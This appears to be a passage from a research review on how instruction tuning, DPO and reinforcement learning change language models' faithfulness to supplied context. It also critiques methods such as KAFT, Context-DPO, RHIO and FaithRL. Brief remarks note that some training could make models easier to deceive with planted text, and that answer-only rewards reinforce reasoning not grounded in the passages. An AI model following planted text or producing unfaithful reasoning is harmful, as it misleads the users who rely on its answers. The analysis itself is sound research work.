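In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three public instruction datasets, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca, and tested them every 50 steps on questions with counterfactual contexts. One passage describes a 2030 earthquake that destroyed Kabul and led the Afghan government to move the capital to Herat. Another credits the *Iliad* to Johannes Kepler. A third kind of test has no document. The prompt asks for a phrase ending in "heavy" and supplies "Absence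 makes the heart grow", so the model has to write "heavy" instead of the usual "fonder".

As Llama-2-7B was trained on TULU, the share of its answers that followed the context rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. On the passages about world events alone, the share rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Meanwhile, the model's average score on four standard benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, kept improving. Goyal and colleagues call this pattern context-parametric inversion and found it in all three model families and with all three datasets.

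The model lost about 25 of the 30 points it had gained but still ended slightly above the untuned model. Part of the early gain may have come from the model learning to answer questions at all, which a purely pretrained model does unreliably.

A developer could easily miss the decline, because ordinary reading tests use true passages and so don't show whether a model is reading the passage or answering from memory. Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because performance on the famous-quotation test peaked well before the model had seen all the training data once. Telling the model to answer only from the context did not prevent the decline.

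### Why the loss pulls the model back towards memory

Goyal and colleagues tested three explanations by changing the training data for Llama-2-7B. The first was that the model had memorized more facts during tuning. They removed the roughly 5% of Alpaca examples that mention countries or their capitals, then tested the model on passages that changed countries' capitals. Its reliance on context still rose and fell.

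Training on only the Alpaca examples that come with a context, about 30% of the dataset, produced the same decline. This is evidence against the second explanation, that too few examples included a context. Training on SQuAD, a reading dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word, also produced the decline.

The third explanation was that many contexts are redundant. Suppose one training example says that Emmy loved playing the violin and asks which instrument she played, while another says the same about Einstein. The model has to read the context to answer the first, but it may already know the answer to the second. Goyal et al. call the first kind context-critical. To find such examples, they measured how well a model predicted each answer without the context, then removed the 25% of examples with the most predictable answers. In training on the remaining examples,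 reliance on context barely fell with Alpaca and did not fall with SQuAD.

This is the best causal evidence in the study, because the researchers chose which examples to remove. The smaller amount of data is unlikely to explain the result, since the context-only subset of Alpaca was much smaller than the full dataset and still produced the decline. But the filter doesn't perfectly isolate memorized facts, because it also removes easy answers in general, including long ones whose later words follow from their earlier words.

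The SFT loss explains why redundant examples would matter late in training and not at the start. For a single-token answer with probability p, the loss pushes up the answer's raw score with a force of 1 − p. The following numbers are invented to show the effect:

| | Probability of "violin" early on | Force | Probability later | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emmy (needs the context) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
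| Einstein (already known) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Early in training, the Emmy example has the most influence on the model, which can improve on it only by attending to the passage. Once the model has learned this, the Emmy example has almost no influence, and the Einstein example now has five times as much. If Einstein's name is a stronger cue for "violin" than the passage is, the model can lower the loss further by shifting attention from the passage to the name. This does no harm in training, where the name and the passage lead to the same answer. But if a user later supplies a document that says Einstein played the cello, the shift makes the model more likely to answer "violin".

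Goyal and colleagues proved that this reversal occurs in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input is a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". They assumed that context-critical examples were at least as numerous as redundant ones, and that training changed only where the model directs its attention. They then measured the preference for context as

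preference for context = p(context answer) / [ p(context answer) + p(memorized answer) ]

With a suitable step size, this ratio rises in the first training step and falls in the second. A further result shows that when training also changes what the attention head carries forward, the model starts to memorize the answers to context-critical examples. The Emmy example then gradually becomes one the model can answer from memory, like the Einstein example. Attention to the context in Llama-2-7B also rose and then fell during tuning on Alpaca, but the researchers do not treat this as proof that the large model works like the small one.

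### Remedies with narrow gains

Filtering out redundant examples lowers scores on standard benchmarks and is difficult with datasets that do not store the context separately from the question. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried two other remedies on Llama-2-7B.

They first added counterfactual passages made by swapping names. With Alpaca, where these equalled 10% of the original data, the model followed altered biographies much more often, but it did no better on the famous quotations, and its SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. With TULU, where they equalled only 1%, SQuAD accuracy hardly changed, but the gain on biographies was minimal and the decline continued. The model seems to have learned to handle one kind of altered passage rather than to give the prompt priority over memory in general.

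The second remedy was to train only the query and key weights, which determine where attention goes, and freeze the rest, which store more of the facts. This helped on the world-events passages but not on the biographies or quotations, and it could lower standard benchmark scores.

### Missing a sentence that nothing contradicts

Instruction tuning can also weaken a model's simpler ability to retrieve a sentence from a long text. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park within a long, irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it. They compared eight open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. Most made more errors after tuning, even though the sentence conflicts little with what a model has already learned.

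The errors depended on the chat template, the markers that separate a user's text from the assistant's. Without the template, the tuned models did better, and some beat their pretrained versions. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, recalled 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. The tuned models could therefore still find the sentence, but they did so less reliably in the format in which people normally use them.

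Wang and colleagues found that the template reduced attention to the user's text in every model they examined. When they increased that attention in Llama-2-13B-Chat, recall rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, recovering about half of the loss. This is better evidence than the correlation alone that reduced attention contributes to the loss, but it can't be the whole explanation, because some models with reduced attention still found the sentence every time in texts of up to 4,000 tokens. The comparison also can't attribute the loss to SFT alone, because developers usually follow SFT with other post-training.

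To reduce the loss, Wang et al. gave each training response a context-dependency score:

score = average over response tokens of [ the largest share of attention that any one head gives to the user's text ]

The researchers computed the score at one middle layer. If the shares for a three-token response are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the score is 0.7. They counted responses above 0.6 as context-dependent. Only 10% of responses in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM met this threshold. During training, they added a special indicator token to the prompts for those context-dependent responses, so that the model would associate the token with attending closely to the context. At test time, they added it to every prompt.

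They tried this with three models, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on each of the three datasets. SQuAD scores rose in all nine cases, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. The largest change was in Llama-2-7B when trained on ShareGPT. Its recall of hidden sentences rose from 33.8% to 70.1%, but its rating on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored out of 10, fell from 6.49 to 5.74. MT-Bench ratings fell in three of the nine cases and rose in the other six. Wang and colleagues warn that the token may also pick up the style of the examples it marks.

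A tuned TinyLlama-1.1B supplied the scores for all three models. This is a little odd, because the researchers argue that whether an example needs its context depends on what the model has already learned, and Llama-3-8B has presumably learned many facts that TinyLlama can get only from the context.

### Tuning the same model with and without documents

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, trained two copies each of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the same 29,000 instructions and responses, but gave only one copy relevant documents as well. With documents available at test time, the copies trained with them scored 5.5 percentage points higher on average across 11 datasets. The gain was larger on NQ Conflict, a set of questions with counterfactual passages, where training with documents raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 60.7% to 72.3%.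 It lowered some scores, including Qwen-2.5-7B's on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, from 60.0% to 54.2%.

An earlier version of the study, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), presents this training as a method called CINGS. It places each document just before the part of the response that uses it and computes the loss only on the response. Lee and colleagues varied both choices with Llama-3.1-8B and obtained these scores, in percent:

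| Position of the document in training | Loss includes the document | Average of 11 datasets | NQ Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | – | 57.7 | 60.7 |
| In the prompt | Yes | 50.3 | 33.6 |
| In the prompt | No | 61.2 | 72.1 |
| In the response | Yes | 55.9 | 47.0 |
| In the response | No | 61.5 | 72.3 |

The document's position made little difference as long as the loss excluded the document. Ordinary SFT with the document in the prompt and the loss computed only on the answer therefore gets nearly all of the benefit. Including the document in the loss made the model worse than training with no documents at all. Lee et al. suggest that a model trained to predict a document's words stores its contents in the weights instead of learning to look them up.

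When the researchers gave no document at test time, the copies trained with documents recalled fewer answers than the others. The 2025 version attributes this to gradual forgetting, but a later experiment suggests that it happened at least partly because training with documents makes a model store less of what it is taught. In that experiment, the researchers trained further copies on false facts, with and without documents stating them. The copy trained without documents memorized more of the false facts and forgot more of the true ones. Storing less is a disadvantage when the training facts are true and useful.

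These results do not necessarily conflict with the inversion, even though Goyal and colleagues saw reliance on context fall when every training example had a context. Lee and colleagues compared two finished models, and neither comparison shows whether reliance was higher earlier in training. A model trained with documents could finish training more reliant on context than one trained without them, but less reliant than it was at its own peak.

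A developer who needs both abilities can mix the two kinds of data, and an even split gave the best balance. Keeping two separate models and choosing between them based on whether the prompt contains a document scored slightly higher, averaging 56.7 against 55.6 for a mixed model. That is a small gain for maintaining two models, although the team saw a similar trend with small add-on sets of weights, which take less storage. This method also depends on the supplied document being relevant and reliable.

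### The cost to general instruction following

Training a model on tasks with supplied documents can also make it worse at responding to open-ended requests. In an early experiment, *Dancing in Chains* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tuned Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on the first LLaMA, on question answering and summarization with supplied passages. GPT-4's rating of how well the tuned model followed general instructions fell by 37.9%, from 0.79 to 0.49.

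Some of the fall came from shorter responses. Answers in one of the training sets averaged 6 tokens, compared with 305 in typical instruction data, and a model trained on them learns to write less. On a separate sample of requests, the rating fell by 36.8% overall, but by only 22.0% among responses that stayed about the same length. The remaining fall suggests that quality suffered too, although requests that still get a full-length response may differ in other ways.

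Wu and colleagues also reversed the order, tuning LLaMA-7B first on tasks with passages and then on general instructions without them. Its instruction-following rating rose from 0.30 to 0.74, while its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. A model scored faithfulness by checking whether the passage supported each sentence. Both short and long responses became less faithful, so longer answers were not the only reason for the drop.

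These figures describe training on one kind of data after the other, with nothing in the second stage to preserve what the model learned in the first. Training Vicuna-7B on a mixture of the two brought its instruction-following rating back to 0.75, with faithfulness at 0.80, close to the 0.82 from training on passages alone. The trade-off therefore came mostly from leaving out one kind of example. The researchers improved on the mixture by generating several responses per prompt, scoring them automatically and training on the best. With 2,000 such responses, faithfulness reached 0.92 and instruction following 0.77. The selection used some of the same measures as the final evaluation, which may overstate the gains, but they also appeared on datasets the model had not trained on.

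### What changes after SFT

Later stages of post-training can alter these habits again. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) examined which contexts models follow after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answers. They used two Llama models and two OLMo-2 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each trait of a context, such as its length, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen context the model followed had a higher value than a randomly chosen one it didn't follow. A probability of 0.5 means the trait doesn't predict whether the model follows the context.

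During SFT, all four models became more likely to follow contexts that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. This pattern held across three test sets, which suggests that the effect is general. But the researchers did not shorten or rewrite individual passages, so the measure can't distinguish whether the models prefer short contexts or short contexts tend to come with easier questions.

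The study also raises doubts about how general inversion is. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on counterfactual questions, including a set from Goyal and colleagues, stayed at around 80 to 90% throughout SFT and DPO. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the researchers could have missed a brief early peak, but not a lasting fall to 35%. The model was smaller and its training data were different, so the result doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it does show that a large decline is not inevitable. A 1-billion-parameter model may have kept its accuracy because it had memorized facts less well, which would fit Fouilhé and colleagues' finding that larger models give memorized answers more often.

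DPO returned Llama-3.2-1B's preferences to roughly their level before SFT, but it strengthened Llama-3.1-8B's preference for contexts worded like the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this difference to the preference data. In the larger model's data, the preferred side of each pair resembled the question more than the rejected side did, and the margin was about four times as large as in the smaller model's data. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the two models also differ in size and SFT data, and the pattern was less consistent on a fact-checking test. Training the same model separately on two sets of pairs that differ only in this margin would test the hypothesis properly.

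Reinforcement learning mostly preserved the direction of DPO's effects. The researchers measured this only in finished models, because following the reinforcement learning stage step by step would have taken about 344 hours of computation, compared with 24 for SFT.

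## Training experiments with supervised examples and preference pairs

General instruction tuning changes how a model uses its context only as a side effect. Other researchers have trained models directly for context faithfulness, using supervised examples or preference pairs in which the correct answer depends on the context. Their methods differ mainly in whether they train on wrong answers and, if so, how they obtain them.

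### Teaching a model when to follow the text

*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues at Google, 2022) introduced an early method called knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT). It aimed to make models prioritize relevant context over memory, and memory over irrelevant context. A context counted as relevant only if it logically implied an answer, so a passage on the right topic could still be irrelevant.

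One training question asks in which country Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance, and the passage names Hungary. To alter the passage, the researchers prompted a language model with examples from a game of writing fake answers, took its suggestion of Russia, and replaced every "Hungary" with "Russia". For a question like this one, KAFT uses the following targets:

| Context | Target answer |
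|---|---|
| Original passage | Hungary (from context) |
| Altered passage | Russia (from context) |
| Irrelevant passage | The model's own answer before training (irrelevant context) |
| None | The model's own answer before training (empty context) |

The words in brackets are part of the target, so the model also learns to label where its answer came from. The third row differs from most question-answering datasets, which asked for the true answer even when the passage did not contain it. Li and colleagues argued that this teaches a model to ignore passages, so they used the model's own earlier answer as the target, even if it was wrong. This required building a new dataset for each model.

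A model trained with KAFT still answers when the evidence is missing, which PFaithBench defines as over-answering. But the user can see from the label that the answer did not come from the passage.

The researchers trained T5 models with 3 and 13 billion parameters and PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion. They tested them on altered passages from TriviaQA, which was also in the training mix, using only questions that all five models could answer from memory. For the baseline, they fine-tuned the models on the same data without the altered passages, always with the true answer as the target. PaLM-540B followed the altered passages 24 times as often after KAFT as after baseline training. This multiple makes the result sound larger than it is because the baseline score was so low. It was at most about 4%, since no score can exceed 100%.

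The test with irrelevant passages came from SQuAD 2.0, which was also in the training mix. On this test, the tuned PaLM-540B avoided extracting an answer from the passage 6 times as often as the baseline and 1.6 times as often as the untuned model.

Some of the variants give better evidence of transfer. Li and colleagues trained versions with no altered passages at all and measured how often they followed altered TriviaQA passages, in percent:

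| Training data | PaLM-62B | T5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, true answer always the target | 15 | 37 |
| KAFT without altered passages | 33 | 54 |
| KAFT without altered passages or TriviaQA | 52 | 69 |

The models in the last row had never trained on the test's dataset or on counterfactual contexts, and they did best of the three. TriviaQA's passages came from a search system, and even after filtering, many do not support the answer they are paired with. Removing those passages therefore removed examples that reward ignoring the context. Goyal and colleagues later found something similar when they filtered out examples that a model could answer without reading the context.

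Training on false passages could also have taught the models false facts. Li and colleagues checked for this by asking the models the training questions again without any passage. The share of answers matching the fake ones rose most in the smaller T5 model, by 1.1 percentage points, from 6.1% to 7.2%.

### Faithful and stubborn answers

KAFT shows a model only what to write. Bi and colleagues, who built the ConFiQA benchmark of altered passages, also used its material to show models what not to write. Their method, Context-DPO, works as follows:

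1. A program alters a passage as in ConFiQA. For instance, the film *Gully Boy* really comes from India, whose currency is the rupee, but the altered passage says that it comes from the United States, whose currency is the dollar.
2. The program fills in sentence templates to write two answers, a faithful one based on the altered facts and a "stubborn" one based on the real ones from Wikidata.
3. DPO trains the model to prefer the faithful answer.

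The resulting training item looks like this, with the answers lightly reworded:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The altered passage, then a question about the currency of the film's country of origin |
| Preferred answer | The film originated from the United States, and the currency of the United States is the dollar. |
| Rejected answer | The film originated from India, and the currency of India is the rupee. |

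The rejected answer, which ignores the context, is meant to imitate what the model would recall from pretraining, but it comes from the database. A model that learned nothing about *Gully Boy* in pretraining therefore trains on the same rejected answer as one that learned a lot about the film.

The altered passage also calls the film American but still describes it as a Hindi-language musical. One sentence begins "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", presumably because the program mistook "in" for an abbreviation of India. A real news update would not contain such errors, and a model could learn to treat them as a sign that it should follow the text.

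Bi and colleagues trained four chat models. The table gives the percentage of faithful answers on the three parts of ConFiQA: QA (single facts), MR (chains with one false fact) and MC (chains in which every fact is false). The prompting baseline attributes the passage to someone called Bob and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The SFT baseline trains only on the faithful answers.

| Model | Untrained | Prompting | SFT | Context-DPO |
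|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 61.5 / 45.4 / 38.8 | 77.3 / 52.0 / 50.7 | 63.2 / 46.7 / 39.3 | 92.3 / 54.3 / 52.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 35.8 / 30.6 / 21.7 | 32.7 / 24.0 / 13.0 | 36.9 / 32.7 / 23.5 | 69.7 / 54.6 / 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.3 / 21.7 / 14.1 | 60.3 / 33.0 / 26.7 | 39.4 / 22.1 / 13.8 | 78.6 / 48.7 / 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 24.0 / 21.7 / 10.0 | 58.0 / 43.3 / 31.0 | 24.8 / 21.9 / 11.5 | 74.3 / 61.2 / 54.9 |

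Bi and colleagues summarize these results as average relative gains ranging from 35% for Llama-2 to 280% for Qwen2. Relative gains are large when the starting score is small. The average gain was about 18 percentage points for Llama-2 and 45 for Qwen2.

Context-DPO compares less favourably with prompting. On the two multi-step parts, it beat the prompt by only about two points for Llama-2. All of Llama-2's scores for these two methods are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests that the researchers may have tested about 300 questions per part instead of 6,000. If so, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. However, the prompt made Llama-3 worse, so it cannot replace training for all models.

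Training also reduced stubborn answers more reliably than it improved reasoning. On the MC part, the share of Llama-2's answers that matched memory fell from 24.7% to 12.3%, but the share that matched neither the context nor memory stayed at about 35%. The share matching neither fell substantially in the other three models.

SFT changed no score by more than about two points. Bi and colleagues conclude that SFT fails to generalize and that preference pairs convey the training signal better. But SFT had little effect even on material like its training data, so the model may have been trained too little or with poor settings. SFT worked much better in the other experiments described here, so this one is weak evidence for preferring DPO.

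Bi and colleagues made the training pairs and the test with the same relations, templates and editing program, which limits what the table can show. When researchers test their own method on their own benchmark, a high score shows that training can produce the behaviour, but not that the behaviour is general. Showing that it is general requires good results on material made in a different way, preferably in tests run by another team.

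Bi and colleagues also tried two other datasets. The first used questions from Natural Questions, which come from real web searches, with passages altered to support a wrong answer. Context-DPO raised the share of responses containing the substituted answer from 51–61% to 89–98%. Prompting alone reached 78–87%, which was 5.5 to 11.1 points below the trained models. The questions are different, but the task is still to follow a passage with a swapped name.

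The second dataset, MQuAKE, changes the format more. Each prompt contains a one-line edit, such as a statement that Nissan is located in China, followed by a question, such as which country the maker of the Nissan 200SX is located in. With one worked example in the prompt, training raised accuracy by 5.3 points in Llama-2 and by 13 to 21 points in the other models. This is the best evidence of transfer in the study, although the model must again accept a false fact about a well-known subject.

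DPO can reduce its loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. On MQuAKE, training not only suppressed the rejected answer but also made the answer that follows the context more likely. At the word where the two answers diverge, the average score of the context's word rose by 17 to 21 percentage points.

### What the TruthfulQA check covers

A model that learns to accept false passages might also become less accurate in general. To check this, Bi and colleagues tested the models without a passage on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions likely to elicit popular misconceptions. Averaged over the four models, scores fell by less than one point under each of the three scoring methods. The largest single drop was 2.2 points, for Llama-2. They conclude that training had no negative effect on the models' output without a context.

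That seems roughly right for factual multiple-choice questions, but the check leaves out the situations where this training is most likely to do harm. Every training prompt contained an answer the model was supposed to take from the passage. None rewarded it for reporting that evidence was missing or for disregarding an irrelevant document, as KAFT's third kind of example did. Context-DPO could therefore increase over-answering, or make a model easier to deceive with planted text, without changing its TruthfulQA score. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether the model still writes good long answers. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively validate the method in ordinary retrieval, where most passages are true.

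### Realistic errors from disabled attention heads

Every stubborn answer in Context-DPO makes the same kind of error, replacing the passage's facts with the real ones. Errors in long answers vary much more. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) produced more varied errors by deliberately impairing a model. Their method, RHIO, targets retrieval heads, which earlier work identified as the attention heads that do most of the copying from the context into the output. Setting these heads' attention weights to zero leaves a model that still writes fluently but makes less use of its documents.

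In a pilot test, disabling 100 of these heads reduced Llama-2-7B-chat's faithfulness score from 80.1% to 35.6%, and Llama-2-70B-chat's from 86.4% to 51.5%. Disabling randomly chosen other heads had no significant effect. Given a passage that puts Lake Kariba's area at 5,580 square kilometres and its capacity at 185 cubic kilometres, an impaired model wrote "over 5,600" and "approximately 180", which are much harder errors to spot than a swapped country name.

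Huang and colleagues also sorted the errors by hand. They classed 36% of the impaired models' errors as fabricated, 50% as incomplete and 14% as inconsistent. The mix was similar for the models' ordinary errors, at 40%, 48% and 12%.

RHIO is mainly a supervised method. It trains a model on faithful and unfaithful answers, each labeled with its own marker, so that the model learns to produce either kind on request. At inference, RHIO runs the model with each marker and combines the two sets of logits using the context-aware decoding formula, with α set to 0.2. Both runs include the context, so the contrast is between the two markers.

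The test was GroundBench, which Huang and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets of questions that need paragraph-length answers. They arranged for the supplied documents to contain enough information to answer each question. A separate model checked every statement in a response against the documents. The average faithfulness scores, in percent, were as follows, with the DPO row calculated from the published scores for the five datasets:

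| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on faithful answers | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| SFT, then DPO with the artificial errors as rejected answers | 76.8 | 79.8 |
| SFT on both kinds of answer, with markers | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Full RHIO, with the contrast between markers | 82.4 | 83.8 |

GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 82.3%, tying with the smaller RHIO model and falling slightly behind the larger one. Most of the improvement over SFT came from training on the unfaithful answers, and the contrast added two to three points. The markers also beat DPO clearly in the 7B model but barely in the 13B one. DPO was a side experiment, so its settings may have received less attention.

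Another comparison changed only how the wrong answers were produced. Swapping names in good answers gave the 7B model a score of 73.4%, hardly better than SFT alone. Prompting a model to write unfaithful answers gave 76.4%, and disabling retrieval heads gave 80.0%. How realistic the wrong answers are seems to matter a lot for long answers. This experiment doesn't show that Context-DPO would fail on long answers, because it did not include the altered passages that Context-DPO also uses in its pairs.

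The training data came from FRONT, a collection of real user questions with documents, and not from any of the GroundBench datasets, so the gains transferred to new datasets. But all five GroundBench datasets pose the same kind of task as FRONT, a long answer based on retrieved documents, so the results provide little evidence about other tasks. GroundBench also can't measure over-answering, because its documents always contain enough information to answer the question.

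Some of the gain in faithfulness came from leaving content out. On questions from Reddit, the 7B model's answers covered 42.1% of the claims in the reference answers, compared with 47.9% after SFT and 59.0% for GPT-4o. Human raters were more positive about a sample of answers. They judged 87.5% of the 13B model's output fully supported, compared with 76.8% for SFT and 86.5% for GPT-4o. They rated its completeness at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for SFT and 4.2 for GPT-4o.

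### Pairs made by removing claims

He and colleagues made preference pairs without using false statements or impaired models. Their model, PIC-LM, starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learns to write from a list of claims, as their PIC-Bench benchmark requires. They first trained it with SFT on about 4,400 examples, nearly all filtered so that the response matched its claims exactly. They then used a version of DPO that divides each answer's score by its length.

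Suppose a list says when Toni Morrison was born and died, and that *Beloved* won a Pulitzer Prize, and response A uses all three claims. The researchers delete some claims at random, here the one about the prize, and have the SFT model write response B from the shorter list. A is better for the full list because B leaves out the prize, but B is better for the short list because A adds a claim the list doesn't support. The added claim is true, so the model can't learn the preference by telling truth from falsehood and has to compare the response with the list.

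Each pair of responses can therefore make either of two training items. He and colleagues choose between them with a cheap automatic signal, which is why they call the method weakly supervised. An ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sees the instruction without any claims and computes

score = σ( average log p of A's last tokens − average log p of B's last tokens )

where σ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. If the averages are −1.0 and −1.5, the score is σ(0.5), or 0.62. Above a threshold of 0.5 for tasks that require every claim, or 0.3 for tasks that allow a selection, the full list and response A become the preferred combination. Otherwise the short list and response B do. The idea is that a response that has lost essential claims will look like a poor answer to the instruction.

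This signal contributed little. Choosing at random lowered the average F1 from 91.0% to 90.3% and slightly lowered the rating for following instructions. Most of the benefit must come from the reversible pairs.

On the six PIC-Bench tasks that require every claim, average F1 rose from 69.1% in the original Llama model to 81.9% after SFT and 91.0% after DPO. The share of perfect responses rose from 3.7% to 28.0%. On the two tasks that let the model choose which claims to include, average precision rose from 73.6% to 93.3%. The model's average rating for following instructions also rose, from 3.75 to 3.92 out of 5, so it did not achieve these gains by copying out the list of claims.

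Some tasks resemble the training data more closely than others. The training data included biographies, summaries and document-based answers, but none of the test items. On true biographies of famous people, F1 rose from 83.5% to 96.0%. On a counterfactual version, which attributes a scientist's work to someone like Oscar Wilde, it rose from 23.7% to 81.0%, even though He and colleagues had not deliberately trained on counterfactual material. The counterfactual task accounts for over 40% of the average gain. Without it, the average would have risen from 78.2% to 93.0%, just below GPT-4o's 93.7%.

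He and colleagues also tested the model outside PIC-Bench. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, precision rose from 80.9% to 97.5%. The subject is new, but the format and the scoring are the same as in PIC-Bench. Three other tests used different measures:

| Test | Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | PIC-LM | Best other 8B baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Share of reference answers included | 52.5 | 61.5 | 56.2 |
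| Birthplace questions | Share of claims that are correct | 65.9 | 86.0 | 83.7 |
| QAMPARI | F1 on lists of answers | 13.5 | 22.6 | 18.6 |

ASQA contains ambiguous questions with several valid answers, such as who ruled France in 1830. The models received Wikipedia passages split into claims, the format PIC-LM trained on, which put the original Llama model at a disadvantage. With ordinary passages Llama scored 57.5%, and PIC-LM scored 59.7%, so PIC-LM's lead shrank from 9.0 points to 2.2, which is within the margin of error.

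The choice of pairs also affected this score, which ranged from 66.6% when the rejected response was always the one with missing claims to 55.4% when it was always the one with additions. The score rises with each valid answer a response includes, so training that discourages omissions has an advantage.

For the birthplace questions, which ask for people in some occupation born in a given city, the 8B PIC-LM only wrote the final answer from claims that a larger model had already checked. Llama-3.3-70B drafted a list of names, checked each one five times and kept those that a majority of the checks confirmed. When the only confirmed politician born in Phoenix was Barry Goldwater, the original 8B Llama model also discussed John McCain and Sandra Day O'Connor, while PIC-LM named only Goldwater. PIC-LM scored 20 points higher than the original Llama model, but Ministral-8B, an ordinary instruction-tuned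 model, came within 2.3 points of PIC-LM in the same role. Llama was a weak starting point for this task, and switching to another model of the same size without PIC-LM's training would have produced most of the gain.

The 70B model also judged which claims were true. PIC-LM was not trained to do this, and He and colleagues warn that it is more likely than its starting model to repeat false, toxic or harmful material from its context.

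## Training experiments with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it writes, without needing example answers, so what the model learns depends on what the score measures. The easiest score to compute is whether the final answer matches a reference, but a model can give the right answer without relying on its context.

### Right answers with unfaithful reasoning

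One test question asks for the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team has its headquarters. According to the passages, he started at the club IF Brommapojkarna, and a coach left that club for its "Stockholm rival". Another passage describes Stockholm Arlanda Airport. Qwen3.5-27B gave the correct airport after writing in its reasoning that Bromma is a district of Stockholm. This is true, but it isn't in any of the passages.

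The example comes from *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark that checks reasoning step by step. A step is faithful if the context states everything the step introduces, or if the step follows logically from the context. Human annotators labelled 2,044 steps in 437 responses from ten models. Of the responses with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. The researchers chose responses on which LLM judges had disagreed, so this isn't a rate for ordinary output.

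GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a reward for naming the right airport reinforces the remembered fact about Bromma as strongly as the steps taken from the passages. Goyal and colleagues found a similar problem in SFT, where training examples that a model could answer from memory weakened its use of context.

Pham and colleagues tested this by training three Qwen3 models with GRPO on two sets of questions about multiple passages and two sets of logic exam questions. In one condition, the reward was the word-level F1 score between the model's answer and the reference answer. In the other, the reward also included the fraction of reasoning steps that a separate model classed as faithful. Two LLM judges then scored the trained models' reasoning steps. All figures are in percent.

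| Model | Reward | F1, logic | F1, multiple passages | Faithful steps (Qwen judge) | Faithful steps (Gemma judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Untrained | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| | Answer only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| | Answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| | Answer only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| | Answer and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
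| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| | Answer only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| | Answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

When trained with the answer reward alone, Qwen3-1.7B more than doubled its F1 on multiple passages, but its share of faithful reasoning steps fell from 67.7% to 63.6% according to one judge and from 68.2% to 64.8% according to the other. Faithfulness also fell slightly in the 8B model but rose slightly in the 4B model, so rewarding correct answers doesn't always make reasoning less faithful.

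Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, also got mixed results, this time for the final answers. They trained three small reasoning models on 8,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and tested them on five reading datasets. Each cell in the table below gives the share of answers that Qwen3-32B judged faithful to the context, then F1 against the reference answer. The last column shows results for their method, FaithRL.

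| Model | Untrained | GRPO, correct answers only | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

For Qwen3-1.7B, the correctness reward lowered faithfulness by eight points and raised F1 by less than one point. The DeepSeek model's answers became more faithful, but its reasoning, which had already been poor, became less so. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, 67.4% of its answers had been faithful, but only 6.0% of its responses had no unfaithful sentence in the reasoning. This measure is strict, because a single unfaithful sentence in a long chain of reasoning counts as failure. When Nie and colleagues counted only the sentences that most affected the answer, the figure was 39.1%.

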